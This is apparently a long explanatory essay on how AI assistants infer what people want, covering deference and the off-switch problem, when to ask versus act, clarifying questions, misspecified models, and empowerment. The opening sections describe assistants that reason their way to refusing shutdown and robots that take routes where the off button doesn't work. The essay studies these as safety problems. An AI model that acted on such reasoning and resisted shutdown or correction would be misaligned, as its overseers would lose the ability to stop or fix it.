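The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Its article *updated deference* argues that an assistant that expects to learn more later has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it is still running when it knows enough to act.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an assistant that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and starts making blue paperclips. Its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The assistant concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but a guess between the other two would be right only half the time. If people would achieve more than half of the possible value by themselves, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But the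 assistant can do even better by refusing to be switched off, finding out which of the two they want, and making it. If it refuses and people actually want neither, they can't stop it.

The article considers several ways to keep the assistant deferring to people, but each has a problem. A designer could try to make the assistant believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them. But the assistant defers only because it thinks people are fairly good at pursuing what they want, and if they are, their behaviour shows what that is. The designer could instead arrange for human behaviour to fit all the remaining guesses equally well, but the assistant could then probably find something that scores even better on all of them, such as half paperclips and half staples. If no evidence could ever show which guess is right, the assistant would maximise the average over its guesses, just as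 if it had a fixed objective.

Russell replied to Alexander that the example assumes a prior that gives zero probability to what people really want. An assistant that started with a broad prior would not become certain of something so wrong. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so an assistant that wasn't sure people would allow it would propose it and let them decide. If the assistant ended up with an objective close enough to the true one to give people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be much better off than without the assistant.

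Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an assistant that nobody needs to correct, but if the rule contained a mistake, the assistant wouldn't let anyone fix it.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Russell mainly disagree about whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The snack tray example suggests it could. Choices alone can't distinguish someone who prefers doughnuts from someone who prefers fruit but gives in to temptation, so an assistant could learn all it can from choices, still put 80% on the wrong answer, and then act on it. Yudkowsky goes further and predicts that every rule we can write down leads to disaster, but he hasn't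 proved this. Russell's 99.9% is safe by definition, since it measures what people actually get. But it doesn't show how accurate the prior and the behavioural model must be to achieve that, and small errors in either can sometimes cause large losses.

Russell's point about proposing to observe also has a limit, because the assistant will let people veto its plan only while it treats their veto as more reliable than its own estimate. If the estimate is right, overriding the veto does little harm, just as sensible parents don't do everything an angry toddler demands. The danger is an assistant whose estimate is wrong and that no longer treats people's objections as evidence of the error.

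### Deference as a rule

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain stops deferring when it calculates that deferring is no longer best. A designer can instead impose deference as a rule, so that the assistant stops when told to, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. With this rule, the person gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9, whereas without it they could expect only a loss.

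But the rule works only if the robot can't bypass it. In a variant where the robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route. Carey tried rewarding it for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding the button brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the parts.

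A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley helps explain why this is so difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it as follows. An agent that meets certain conditions will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects when someone does. The paper also examines how far the theorem supports the claim that shutdown is catastrophically difficult. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe assistant needs more than uncertainty. With incomplete preferences, an agent can leave two options unranked, so adding a small bonus to one needn't make the agent prefer it. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another, which comes close to writing a rule into the objective.

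It isn't clear how many real assistants have the right kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that systems usually have settled goals, though it acknowledges that there are rival views. Alexander notes that the standard training for modern AI has no obvious place for uncertainty about the objective. Russell answers that future systems might combine such training with parts that people program directly.

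Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until models of people are much better. Carey wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove it. The module would protect people from a mistaken assistant, but it would also stop the car when the toddler pressed the button, so its designers would have to decide whose instructions count.

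## Deciding whether to ask or to act

In the basic off-switch game, asking has no downside. In practice, questions take time and attention, and an assistant that asked before fetching every snack would be more trouble than walking to the tray yourself. The assistant needs a way to tell when a question is worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a right guess is worth 1 to the person, a wrong guess costs them L, and a question costs c and always settles the matter. If the assistant's best guess has a probability p of being right, acting on it is worth

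$$p-(1-p)L=1-(1-p)(1+L)$$

Asking is worth 1 − c, because the assistant then always gets it right. So asking is better when

$$1-p>\frac{c}{1+L}$$

The assistant should ask while its chance of error is above c/(1 + L). A mistake leaves the person 1 + L worse off than a right guess would, because they lose L and also miss the 1 they would have gained.

Let c be 0.1 and L be 9, so that a wrong order is much worse than none. The assistant should then act only if it is more than 99% confident. Here is what happens at the snack tray as the person takes one doughnut after another, if the assistant starts from even odds and β = 1.

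| Doughnuts in a row | Chance of error | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | −1.69 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 2 | 11.9% | −0.19 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.53 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.93 | 0.90 | Act |

If a wrong snack only wasted the afternoon's treat (L = 0), the assistant could act without asking from the third doughnut on. If L were 99, it should keep asking until the seventh.

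In decision theory, an answer's value of information is how much better the person can expect to do if the assistant hears it before deciding. This value is 0.18 after four doughnuts, which is more than the burden of asking, but 0.07 after five, which is less. These figures are for a single order. If one answer would settle the next 20 orders, and the assistant would learn nothing else in the meantime, each question would prevent 20 times as much harm and the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.05%.

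The use of expected utility to decide when an interface assistant should step in owes much to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action. Horvitz's example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's email and offered to set up appointments. It could open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. The last option matters because the user may not want an appointment. Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The numbers in this table are invented but follow the pattern he describes.

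| What LookOut does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing while the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 33%, ask between 33% and 83%, and open the calendar above 83%. Suppose the user is busy, so that an unwanted question and an unwanted calendar window are each worth 0.2 less. The threshold for opening the calendar stays at 83%, but the threshold for asking rises to 45%, so LookOut interrupts the user less often.

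The timing of a question also affects how much it disrupts the user. Horvitz found that people spent more time on long emails before they were ready to deal with the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the right week instead of asking or guessing.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The rule works well only if the assistant's probability is calibrated, meaning that the assistant is right about 99% of the time when it is 99% confident. The assistant that became almost certain a fruit lover preferred doughnuts would never have asked under this rule.

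LookOut got its probability from an email classifier, which its developers trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. The classifier kept learning from what the user did next. A language model can supply a probability more directly, because it assigns one to every possible next piece of text. A designer can list the possible readings of a request as options A, B and C, ask the model which is right, and use the probability it gives each letter.

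A designer can also have the model generate several interpretations of a request and measure how much they vary. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a method like this in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. The model took eight samples per request and asked a question if they varied by more than a set amount. On three collections of ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.4 made about as many wrong assumptions with the method as without it.

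Another option is to train a model to give good probabilities. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, have a model watch someone's actions, list several goals the person might have, and attach a probability q to each. Its reward is

$$\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal}_i)\,P(\text{goal}_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

The first part rewards putting probability on goals that explain the person's actions and were plausible to begin with. Without the second part, the model would do best to put all its probability on one goal. With both, it scores best by outputting the Bayesian posterior over the goals it has listed. After one doughnut, for example, assigning 73% to doughnuts and 27% to fruit scores −0.69, while assigning 100% to doughnuts scores −1.01. Training doesn't require labels for what the person really wanted, which makes the data much easier to collect. But a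 planning program or another language model supplies the probability of the actions given each goal. If this behavioural model is wrong about the person, the trained model will learn the wrong probabilities.

### Conformal prediction and the KnowNo robot

An older approach accepts that a language model's confidence may be unreliable and corrects for it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide whether the robot should ask which bowl they meant:

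1. Before using the robot, the researchers collected 400 practice scenarios. In each, a language model proposed four possible next steps, the system added "an option not listed here", and the model gave each option a probability.
2. The researchers marked the right option in each scenario and recorded the probability the model had given it.
3. They chose a success rate, such as 85%, and set a cut-off that the right option would have passed in slightly more than that share of the practice scenarios. For 85%, the standard formula requires 341 of the 400.
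4. In a new scenario, the robot kept every option whose probability reached the cut-off. If exactly one was left, it went ahead. Otherwise it asked for help.

With a cut-off of 0.2, a robot would ask if it gave the plastic bowl a probability of 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.25. It would use the plastic bowl without asking if it gave them 0.85 and 0.1.

The method guarantees that the right option passes the cut-off in at least 85% of new scenarios. If the person always picks that option when the robot asks, the robot also chooses the right step at least 85% of the time. A set of practice scenarios could be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly more cautious so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

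The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work, because inaccurate ones lead to more questions rather than more mistakes. After a switch to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, the system still met its target in a test on kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Meeting the target could require frequent help. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, but the language model knew only some of these preferences. With a target of 75%, the arm completed 74% of its 50 trials correctly, but it needed help in 92% of the trials. A version that never asked completed 38% correctly.

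The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- New scenarios have to come from the same source as the practice ones. If a designer sets the cut-off in an office where most people want fruit, the guarantee doesn't carry over to a bakery.
- The person has to answer correctly.
- The text given to the language model has to describe everything that matters, and the robot has to be able to carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen test, it chose a right step 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, although the target was 85%.

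Even when all of these hold, the guarantee is only an average. A robot that succeeds in 95% of easy scenarios and 55% of hard ones reaches 85% overall if three-quarters of the scenarios are easy. The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, whether the robot puts an apple in the wrong bin or metal in a microwave. Under the ask-or-act rule, the robot would need far more confidence before using the microwave.

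### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that has decided to ask still has to find a good question. A common measure is expected information gain, which is how much the answer to a question Q should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the goal G:

$$I=H(G)-\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G\mid Q,A)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average is over the possible answers A. Suppose a travel assistant assigns equal probability to its client wanting each of four hotels, two in the city centre and two near the airport. Its uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking "City centre or airport?" always leaves two hotels, a gain of 1 bit. Asking "Do you want the Grand?" identifies the hotel if the answer is yes, but the more likely answer is no, which leaves three, so the average gain is only 0.81 bits. Asking "Can you tell me more?" could gain anywhere from 0 to 2 bits, depending on the reply.

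A question with higher information gain can have lower value of information. If all four hotels cost the same and suit the client equally well, learning which one they have in mind gains 2 bits but hardly improves their trip. Asking whether they are allergic to feathers might gain much less information but prevent a miserable night.

An assistant can't compute the formula exactly for open-ended requests, because it would have to consider every possible goal and answer. In June 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, got round this by training a small language model to ask useful questions. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal G*. After each question, they measure how much more likely the model considers that goal to be:

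$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)\Big]$$

Here x is the conversation so far and n is the length of the goal's description. R is zero if the model asks nothing, and negative if the exchange makes the true goal seem less likely. For a goal one word long, raising its probability from 50% to 73% gives a reward of 0.38. If the model already assigns the goal a probability of 98%, even an answer that raises it to 100% gives only 0.02, so the model learns to ask when it is uncertain.

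A second language model plays the user and reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it revealed them more freely, the model in training could earn rewards with vague questions and never learn to ask good ones.

Deng and colleagues trained the questioner on shopping tasks and tested it alongside five agents that used tools to handle retail and airline requests. The table shows the averages.

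| Questioner | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Larger model without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Trained questioner | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained questioner asked less than half as often as the larger model and was more useful. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points. There were only 50 airline tasks, so each agent completed fewer than three more of them.

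There wasn't much more than 3.7 points to gain from asking. One of the agents completed 15.4% of the tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. It still completed only 18% when the researchers gave it the user's full intentions at the start, so it was failing mostly for reasons other than not knowing what the user wanted.

The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. This worked as well on the retail tasks, but on the airline tasks the agent did worse than with no questions.

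### What extra questions cost

Telling a model to ask more questions can reduce wrong guesses and still make the conversation worse. Dutta and colleagues measured this with ambiguous trivia questions from the AmbigQA collection. For each question, they gave a simulated user a short list of preferences, such as which country or year the user meant. If GPT-5.4 asked about something on the list, the user answered. If it asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement. If it answered on a wrong assumption, the user corrected it.

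The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with no special instructions, with an instruction to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity, and with a prompt they had refined by studying what went wrong in earlier conversations. The first four rows of the table are averages per conversation, not percentages.

| Measure | No instructions | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
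| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted score) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Conversations with none of these problems | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The model told to ask made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but its conversations were more than twice as long. Many of the extra questions were useless, because they had users confirm things they had already made clear or draw finer distinctions on points already settled. Its accuracy also fell by 3.7 points. But asking doesn't always make answers less accurate. Dutta and colleagues describe accuracy as largely stable across the strategies, and on a collection of chart-drawing tasks it rose slightly, from 69.5% to 70.1%.

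Whether the extra turns are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. On the trivia questions, avoiding each wrong assumption took about 4.3 extra turns. That is too many if the user can correct a wrong answer in one turn, but reasonable if the assistant is about to sign a contract. On the chart tasks, it took only about 1.1 extra turns, probably because a chart leaves fewer things undecided. The refined prompt gave a better balance on the trivia questions, but it did not prevent most of the wrong assumptions.

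A model can also be both efficient and thorough. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed or blurred details in 750 programming problems and counted the turns coding agents took to recover them. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details, averaging 1.5 turns per recovered detail, while the slowest agent averaged 2.4.

### Training assistants to ask

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that training on people's ratings of single replies discourages questions, which Su and Cardie also suspect. Someone rating replies to "Who played Annie?" compares a complete answer with a clarifying question, without seeing where the question would have led.

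Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before rating it. Suppose the raters are equally divided over which of the three Annie films they mean. Naming the actress from the 1982 film satisfies a third of them. Asking which film they mean satisfies all of them, provided the model then answers correctly. If a direct answer does equally well, it is preferred, so the model isn't rewarded for asking about clear requests. In tests with simulated users, three small models trained this way had F1 scores 4 to 5% higher than models trained on ratings of single replies. F1 combines how many of the expected answers a model gives with how many of its answers are right. Because a direct answer is preferred over a question only when the two do equally well, this training puts almost no penalty on asking, which means that c in the ask-or-act rule is close to zero.

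*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) takes the user's time into account when rewarding a model's replies. For each reply the model might give, a language model simulating the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward goes up if the whole conversation achieves the user's goal and if another language model rates it as engaging, and goes down as the conversation gets longer.

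In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes one immediately and, without asking, makes it convert everything to lower case and drop common words. A trained model first asks how the user wants the text split. When only the immediate reply is rated, the ordinary model scores higher because its answer looks more complete. The reward that accounts for later turns is much higher for the question, because asking it leads to code that works.

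Across tests of document editing, programming and maths, the trained models did 18.5% better on average, in relative terms, than the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. In maths, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The conversations were also shorter.

The training made the model better at telling when to ask, but also made it ask more needless questions. On questions unlike those in its training, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it did not directly answer 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, it would ask roughly 5 useful questions and 25 needless ones per 100 requests.

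People still seemed to like the trained model. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the ordinary one and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than those whose assistant was prompted, but not trained, to ask. One participant complained about having to repeat information. The study required at least eight turns of conversation, so it doesn't show how the model would suit someone who wanted a quick answer. Writing a personal statement also benefits from discussion more than most requests do.

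### When the answer is wrong

All these methods rely on users who know what they want and say what it is. The simulated users read from a list or know the correct result, but real people mishear questions, answer carelessly or misjudge what they will enjoy.

Suppose the person's answer is wrong with probability e, and the assistant follows it. Asking is then worth 1 − c − e(1 + L), so the assistant should ask only when

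$$1-p>e+\frac{c}{1+L}$$

If questions are free, asking is worthwhile only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the assistant, as in the off-switch game. With c = 0.1 and L = 9, a 2% error rate in the person's answers raises the threshold for asking from 1% to 3%, so the assistant at the snack tray acts from the fourth doughnut instead of the fifth. With a 5% error rate, it acts from the third. If 20% of answers were wrong, an assistant starting from even odds would do best to fetch nothing, because it would still be too likely to get the order wrong after hearing the answer.

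Asking again helps only if the mistakes are unrelated. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But someone who prefers fruit and gives in to temptation may say "doughnut" every time they are asked in front of the tray. Three such answers are no better than one, and an assistant that treated them as independent would become sure of the wrong preference, as it did from watching.

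When people make up an answer on the spot, the question may have no true answer. An assistant should therefore rely more on answers about facts, such as which bowl the person meant or whether they have an allergy, than on answers about how much they would pay to save an hour. The work on information gain doesn't make this distinction. Its methods reward any answer that makes the recorded goal more likely, and in training there is always a recorded goal.

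An assistant can also make its wrong guesses less harmful, which helps no matter how unreliable the answers are. It could order doughnuts for one day instead of signing the six-month contract. If this lowered the harm of a wrong guess from 9 to 1, and a right guess were still worth 1, the threshold for asking would rise from 1% to 5%, and the assistant could place the order after the third doughnut without asking.

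## Noticing that no available guess fits, and helping anyway

An assistant that asks "doughnut or fruit?" may get an answer even from someone who would rather have cheese, and more questions like it won't reveal that both its guesses are wrong. Some methods let an assistant check whether any of its guesses fits the person well. Others let it help while knowing little or nothing about the person's goal.

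### Learning β instead of assuming it

So far the assistant at the snack tray has mostly taken β, the reliability of the person's choices, as given. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates it from the person's behaviour instead. If one of the assistant's hypotheses is right, the person should look fairly reliable under it. If they look unreliable under all of the hypotheses, the assistant is probably missing the right one.

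Suppose the person takes whichever snack is fresher, and the assistant knows nothing about freshness. The doughnuts are fresher on 12 of 20 days and the fruit on the other 8. With β fixed at 1, the assistant ends up assigning a 98% probability that the person prefers doughnuts (odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1).

Now let β be either 1 or 0, where 0 means that the person's choices have nothing to do with the assistant's hypotheses. If the four combinations start out equally likely, the posterior after the same 20 days is:

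| Hypothesis | β = 1 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 24.9% | 37.3% |
| Prefers fruit | 0.5% | 37.3% |

The probability that the person prefers doughnuts is now only 62%. The assistant also assigns a 75% probability to a β of 0, which is a warning sign.

The assistant doesn't always get the warning when it needs it. The fruit lover who gave in to temptation took 16 doughnuts in 20 days, which is about what a real doughnut lover would do. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that β is 1 and a 97% probability that the person prefers doughnuts. The assistant infers a low β only when behaviour looks random to it, so it doesn't detect a false explanation that fits well.

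### Pushing a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues developed the idea for a robot arm that carries a cup while a person corrects it by pushing. In their example, the robot's hypotheses include the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people. When someone pushes the arm away from their body, the push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table, so an ordinary learning robot infers that the person wants the cup lower.

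Their robot handles each push as follows:

1. It works out how the push would change its planned path, and how this would change the features it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table.
2. It finds the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates β by comparing the two pushes. If the person used much more force than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else.
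4. It converts β into a probability that its known features explain the push. For this it uses earlier pushes by people whom the researchers had told what to correct.
5. It changes its estimate of the person's preferences by a large or small amount depending on that probability.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2-\|u_H^*\|^2\right)}$$

where u_H is the actual push, u*_H is the weakest sufficient push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, here 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a downward push of strength 3 would have been enough to lower the cup as far as it went. If the person pushed with strength 3.2, β is about 2.8. If they pushed mostly sideways with strength 5, β is only 0.22.

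The last step is

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

Here θ̂ is the robot's current feature weights, Φ measures those features along a path, and α is the learning rate. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1. In this method, p falls towards 0 as the robot becomes more certain that it can't explain the push, and at 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

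The researchers first recorded pushes from 12 people. The estimated β was significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew about. In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm while it learned, on four tasks. In the two where the robot knew the relevant feature, the new method did about as well as one that treated every push as reliable. In the other two, where it didn't, the new method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the person had wanted. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. They didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better, as one would expect, since ignoring a misleading push doesn't teach the robot what the push was for.

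The follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), applied the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 combinations of weights on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

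When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for, β was low for every hypothesis. But when the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from those the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop.

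A low β can also wrongly suggest that none of the robot's guesses fits. The robot's formula for staying close to the table implied that the cup should drop to table height at once and stay there, but most people lowered it gradually. Although the robot had a feature for what they wanted, a single demonstration often left it unsure, while all 12 together were enough to make it confident.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people choose. They also expect it to have more trouble with a larger hypothesis space, since some false hypothesis will usually explain any one push. It then takes plentiful and varied evidence to expose the problem.

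It isn't obvious what an assistant should do when it notices that none of its guesses fits. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask, or in some settings discard the correction and carry on. But when the client who hates flying orders a train, discarding the order would be a mistake. In the obedience test for robots with missing features, the robot responds to a similar warning sign by continuing to obey. An assistant can combine the two approaches by booking the train without inferring anything about how the client weighs price against time.

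### Reading an instruction in its original setting

The office worker who asked for a doughnut every day was thinking of working days, so the instruction is good evidence of what they want on a Tuesday in the office but almost no evidence of what they want on a public holiday. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this reasoning for a robot whose designer writes its reward function. The robot treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes only that it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind.

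In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. The probability that she writes down the weights w̃ when her true weights are w* is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

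Here M̃ is the setting she had in mind, and φ(ξ) measures the features of a route ξ, such as its length and how much grass it crosses. The expected value is how much she would actually like, on average, the routes the robot takes in that setting when it follows w̃. This is the Boltzmann model again, with Alice choosing among reward functions instead of snacks.

Since M̃ contains no lava, Alice's true feelings about lava make no difference to how good those routes are. The robot's posterior for the lava weight therefore equals its prior, even if her written function gives lava a definite score.

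The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the reward is 10 for reaching the target and −1 for each step, and the robot thinks the reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be 10, 0 or −10.

| Route | Lava worth 10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, across the lava | 15 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| 8 steps, around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

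A robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava, as does one that takes Alice's function literally and scores lava as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

They tested this in simulation on maps that were 5% lava. When the robot could identify each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped when two sensors that had always matched during training gave conflicting readings on the new terrain, one indicating the target and the other grass. The robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. In a harder test, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. It could still avoid lava, though all the methods did worse when the designer's function relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain types.

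No real designers took part in these tests, and the model assumes that designers make fairly simple mistakes. The robot's prior also has to include the true reward function or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably none of its candidate functions would be right.

Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the new terrain were a pot of gold, the table would look the same, and the robot would avoid it too.

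The worst case also depends on which option the assistant counts as zero. For example, the assistant may not know whether a person prefers a doughnut or fruit. If it sets fruit at 0, the doughnut is worth either 1 or −1. The doughnut's worst case is −1, so the assistant brings fruit. If it sets the doughnut at 0, the same reasoning makes it bring the doughnut. The reference point therefore determines what the assistant brings, and the person's behaviour has no effect on the choice.

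In an early comparison, the best results came from using the robot's average experience in training as the reference point. This assumes that familiar outcomes are acceptable. On a public holiday, it would push an assistant towards delivering the usual doughnut to a locked building, whereas using "do nothing" as the reference point would push it towards staying put. Later work has kept this choice open. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including taking the worst case for each state or for the whole route, and comparing each state with a chosen reference point.

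### When a hidden factor divides people

An assistant that learns from many people can go wrong by treating them as one person. Suppose 80% of an office always takes doughnuts and 20% always takes fruit. If the assistant doesn't record who took what, its data look the same as if one person took doughnuts 80% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, both cases are interpreted as a moderate preference for doughnuts plus some mistakes, although nobody in the office made a mistake.

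Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the data the system learns from, such as who is answering, what instructions they had or what day it is. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on students' ratings. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the ones who need the money.

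They prove that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule also used in elections. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

The rule doesn't account for how much each person cares. Suppose 80% of students would gain 1 from other content and nothing from the grant information, while the other 20% would gain 10 from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The grant information is worth 2 on average and the other content 0.8, but the other content wins 80% of the comparisons and ranks first. Since the system works like an election, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

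Distributional preference learning replaces each answer's single score with a distribution of possible scores. Comparisons between answers can reveal this distribution. If an answer beats excellent answers half the time and loses to terrible ones half the time, a mixture of very high and very low scores can explain the results, but a single middling score can't. The method then measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers. If much of the variation is instead within the scores for each answer, hidden context is probably influencing the comparisons.

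The researchers tested the method on real ratings used to train chatbots. Some raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers, and others to prefer answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. The training data didn't show which instructions each rater had received. The method still detected this hidden factor, and was uncertain about answers where the two aims conflicted.

This uncertainty also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to do things it should refuse. Many of them work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Penalising answers with uncertain scores made the scoring model choose jailbroken answers much less often.

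Such caution assumes we should avoid answers that some people rate very badly. This seems right for instructions on building a weapon, but it wouldn't necessarily help the students who need the grant, because most users would give information about it a low score. The method can show that people disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose view should count.

### Keeping options open

If inferring someone's goal is this unreliable, an assistant might try to help without inferring it. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposes an assistant that increases the person's ability to affect their surroundings. This ability is called empowerment, and in the simplest case it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the person can reach. In one example, a robot opens doors to give the person more places to go, without guessing where they are heading.

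At the snack tray, someone who can get only a doughnut has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If they can also get fruit, they have 1 bit, and if they can choose from four snacks, they have 2. But the person's choices have to affect the outcome. A lift that stopped at random could take them to many floors but would give them no empowerment, because the buttons they pressed would make no difference to where they ended up.

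This approach doesn't need to settle whether the person loves doughnuts or gives in to temptation, because keeping both snacks within reach gives the same empowerment either way. *AvE* reports what is believed to be the first successful test of this method with real users. It also reports that the method couldn't beat an assistant that knew the person's goal. That limitation is reasonable to accept when the goal is hard to infer, but there is little reason to ignore a goal that the person has stated clearly.

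People often want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which builds on this work, gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Similarly, the fruit lover might ask the assistant to keep doughnuts off the tray to avoid temptation, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to refuse.

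Counting options also requires deciding which differences matter. A tray of eight doughnuts with different icings gives 3 bits if each icing counts as a separate outcome, while a tray with one doughnut and one apple gives 1 bit. Most people would say the second tray offers the better choice. A designer who counts all the doughnuts as one outcome is assuming that people don't care much about icing.

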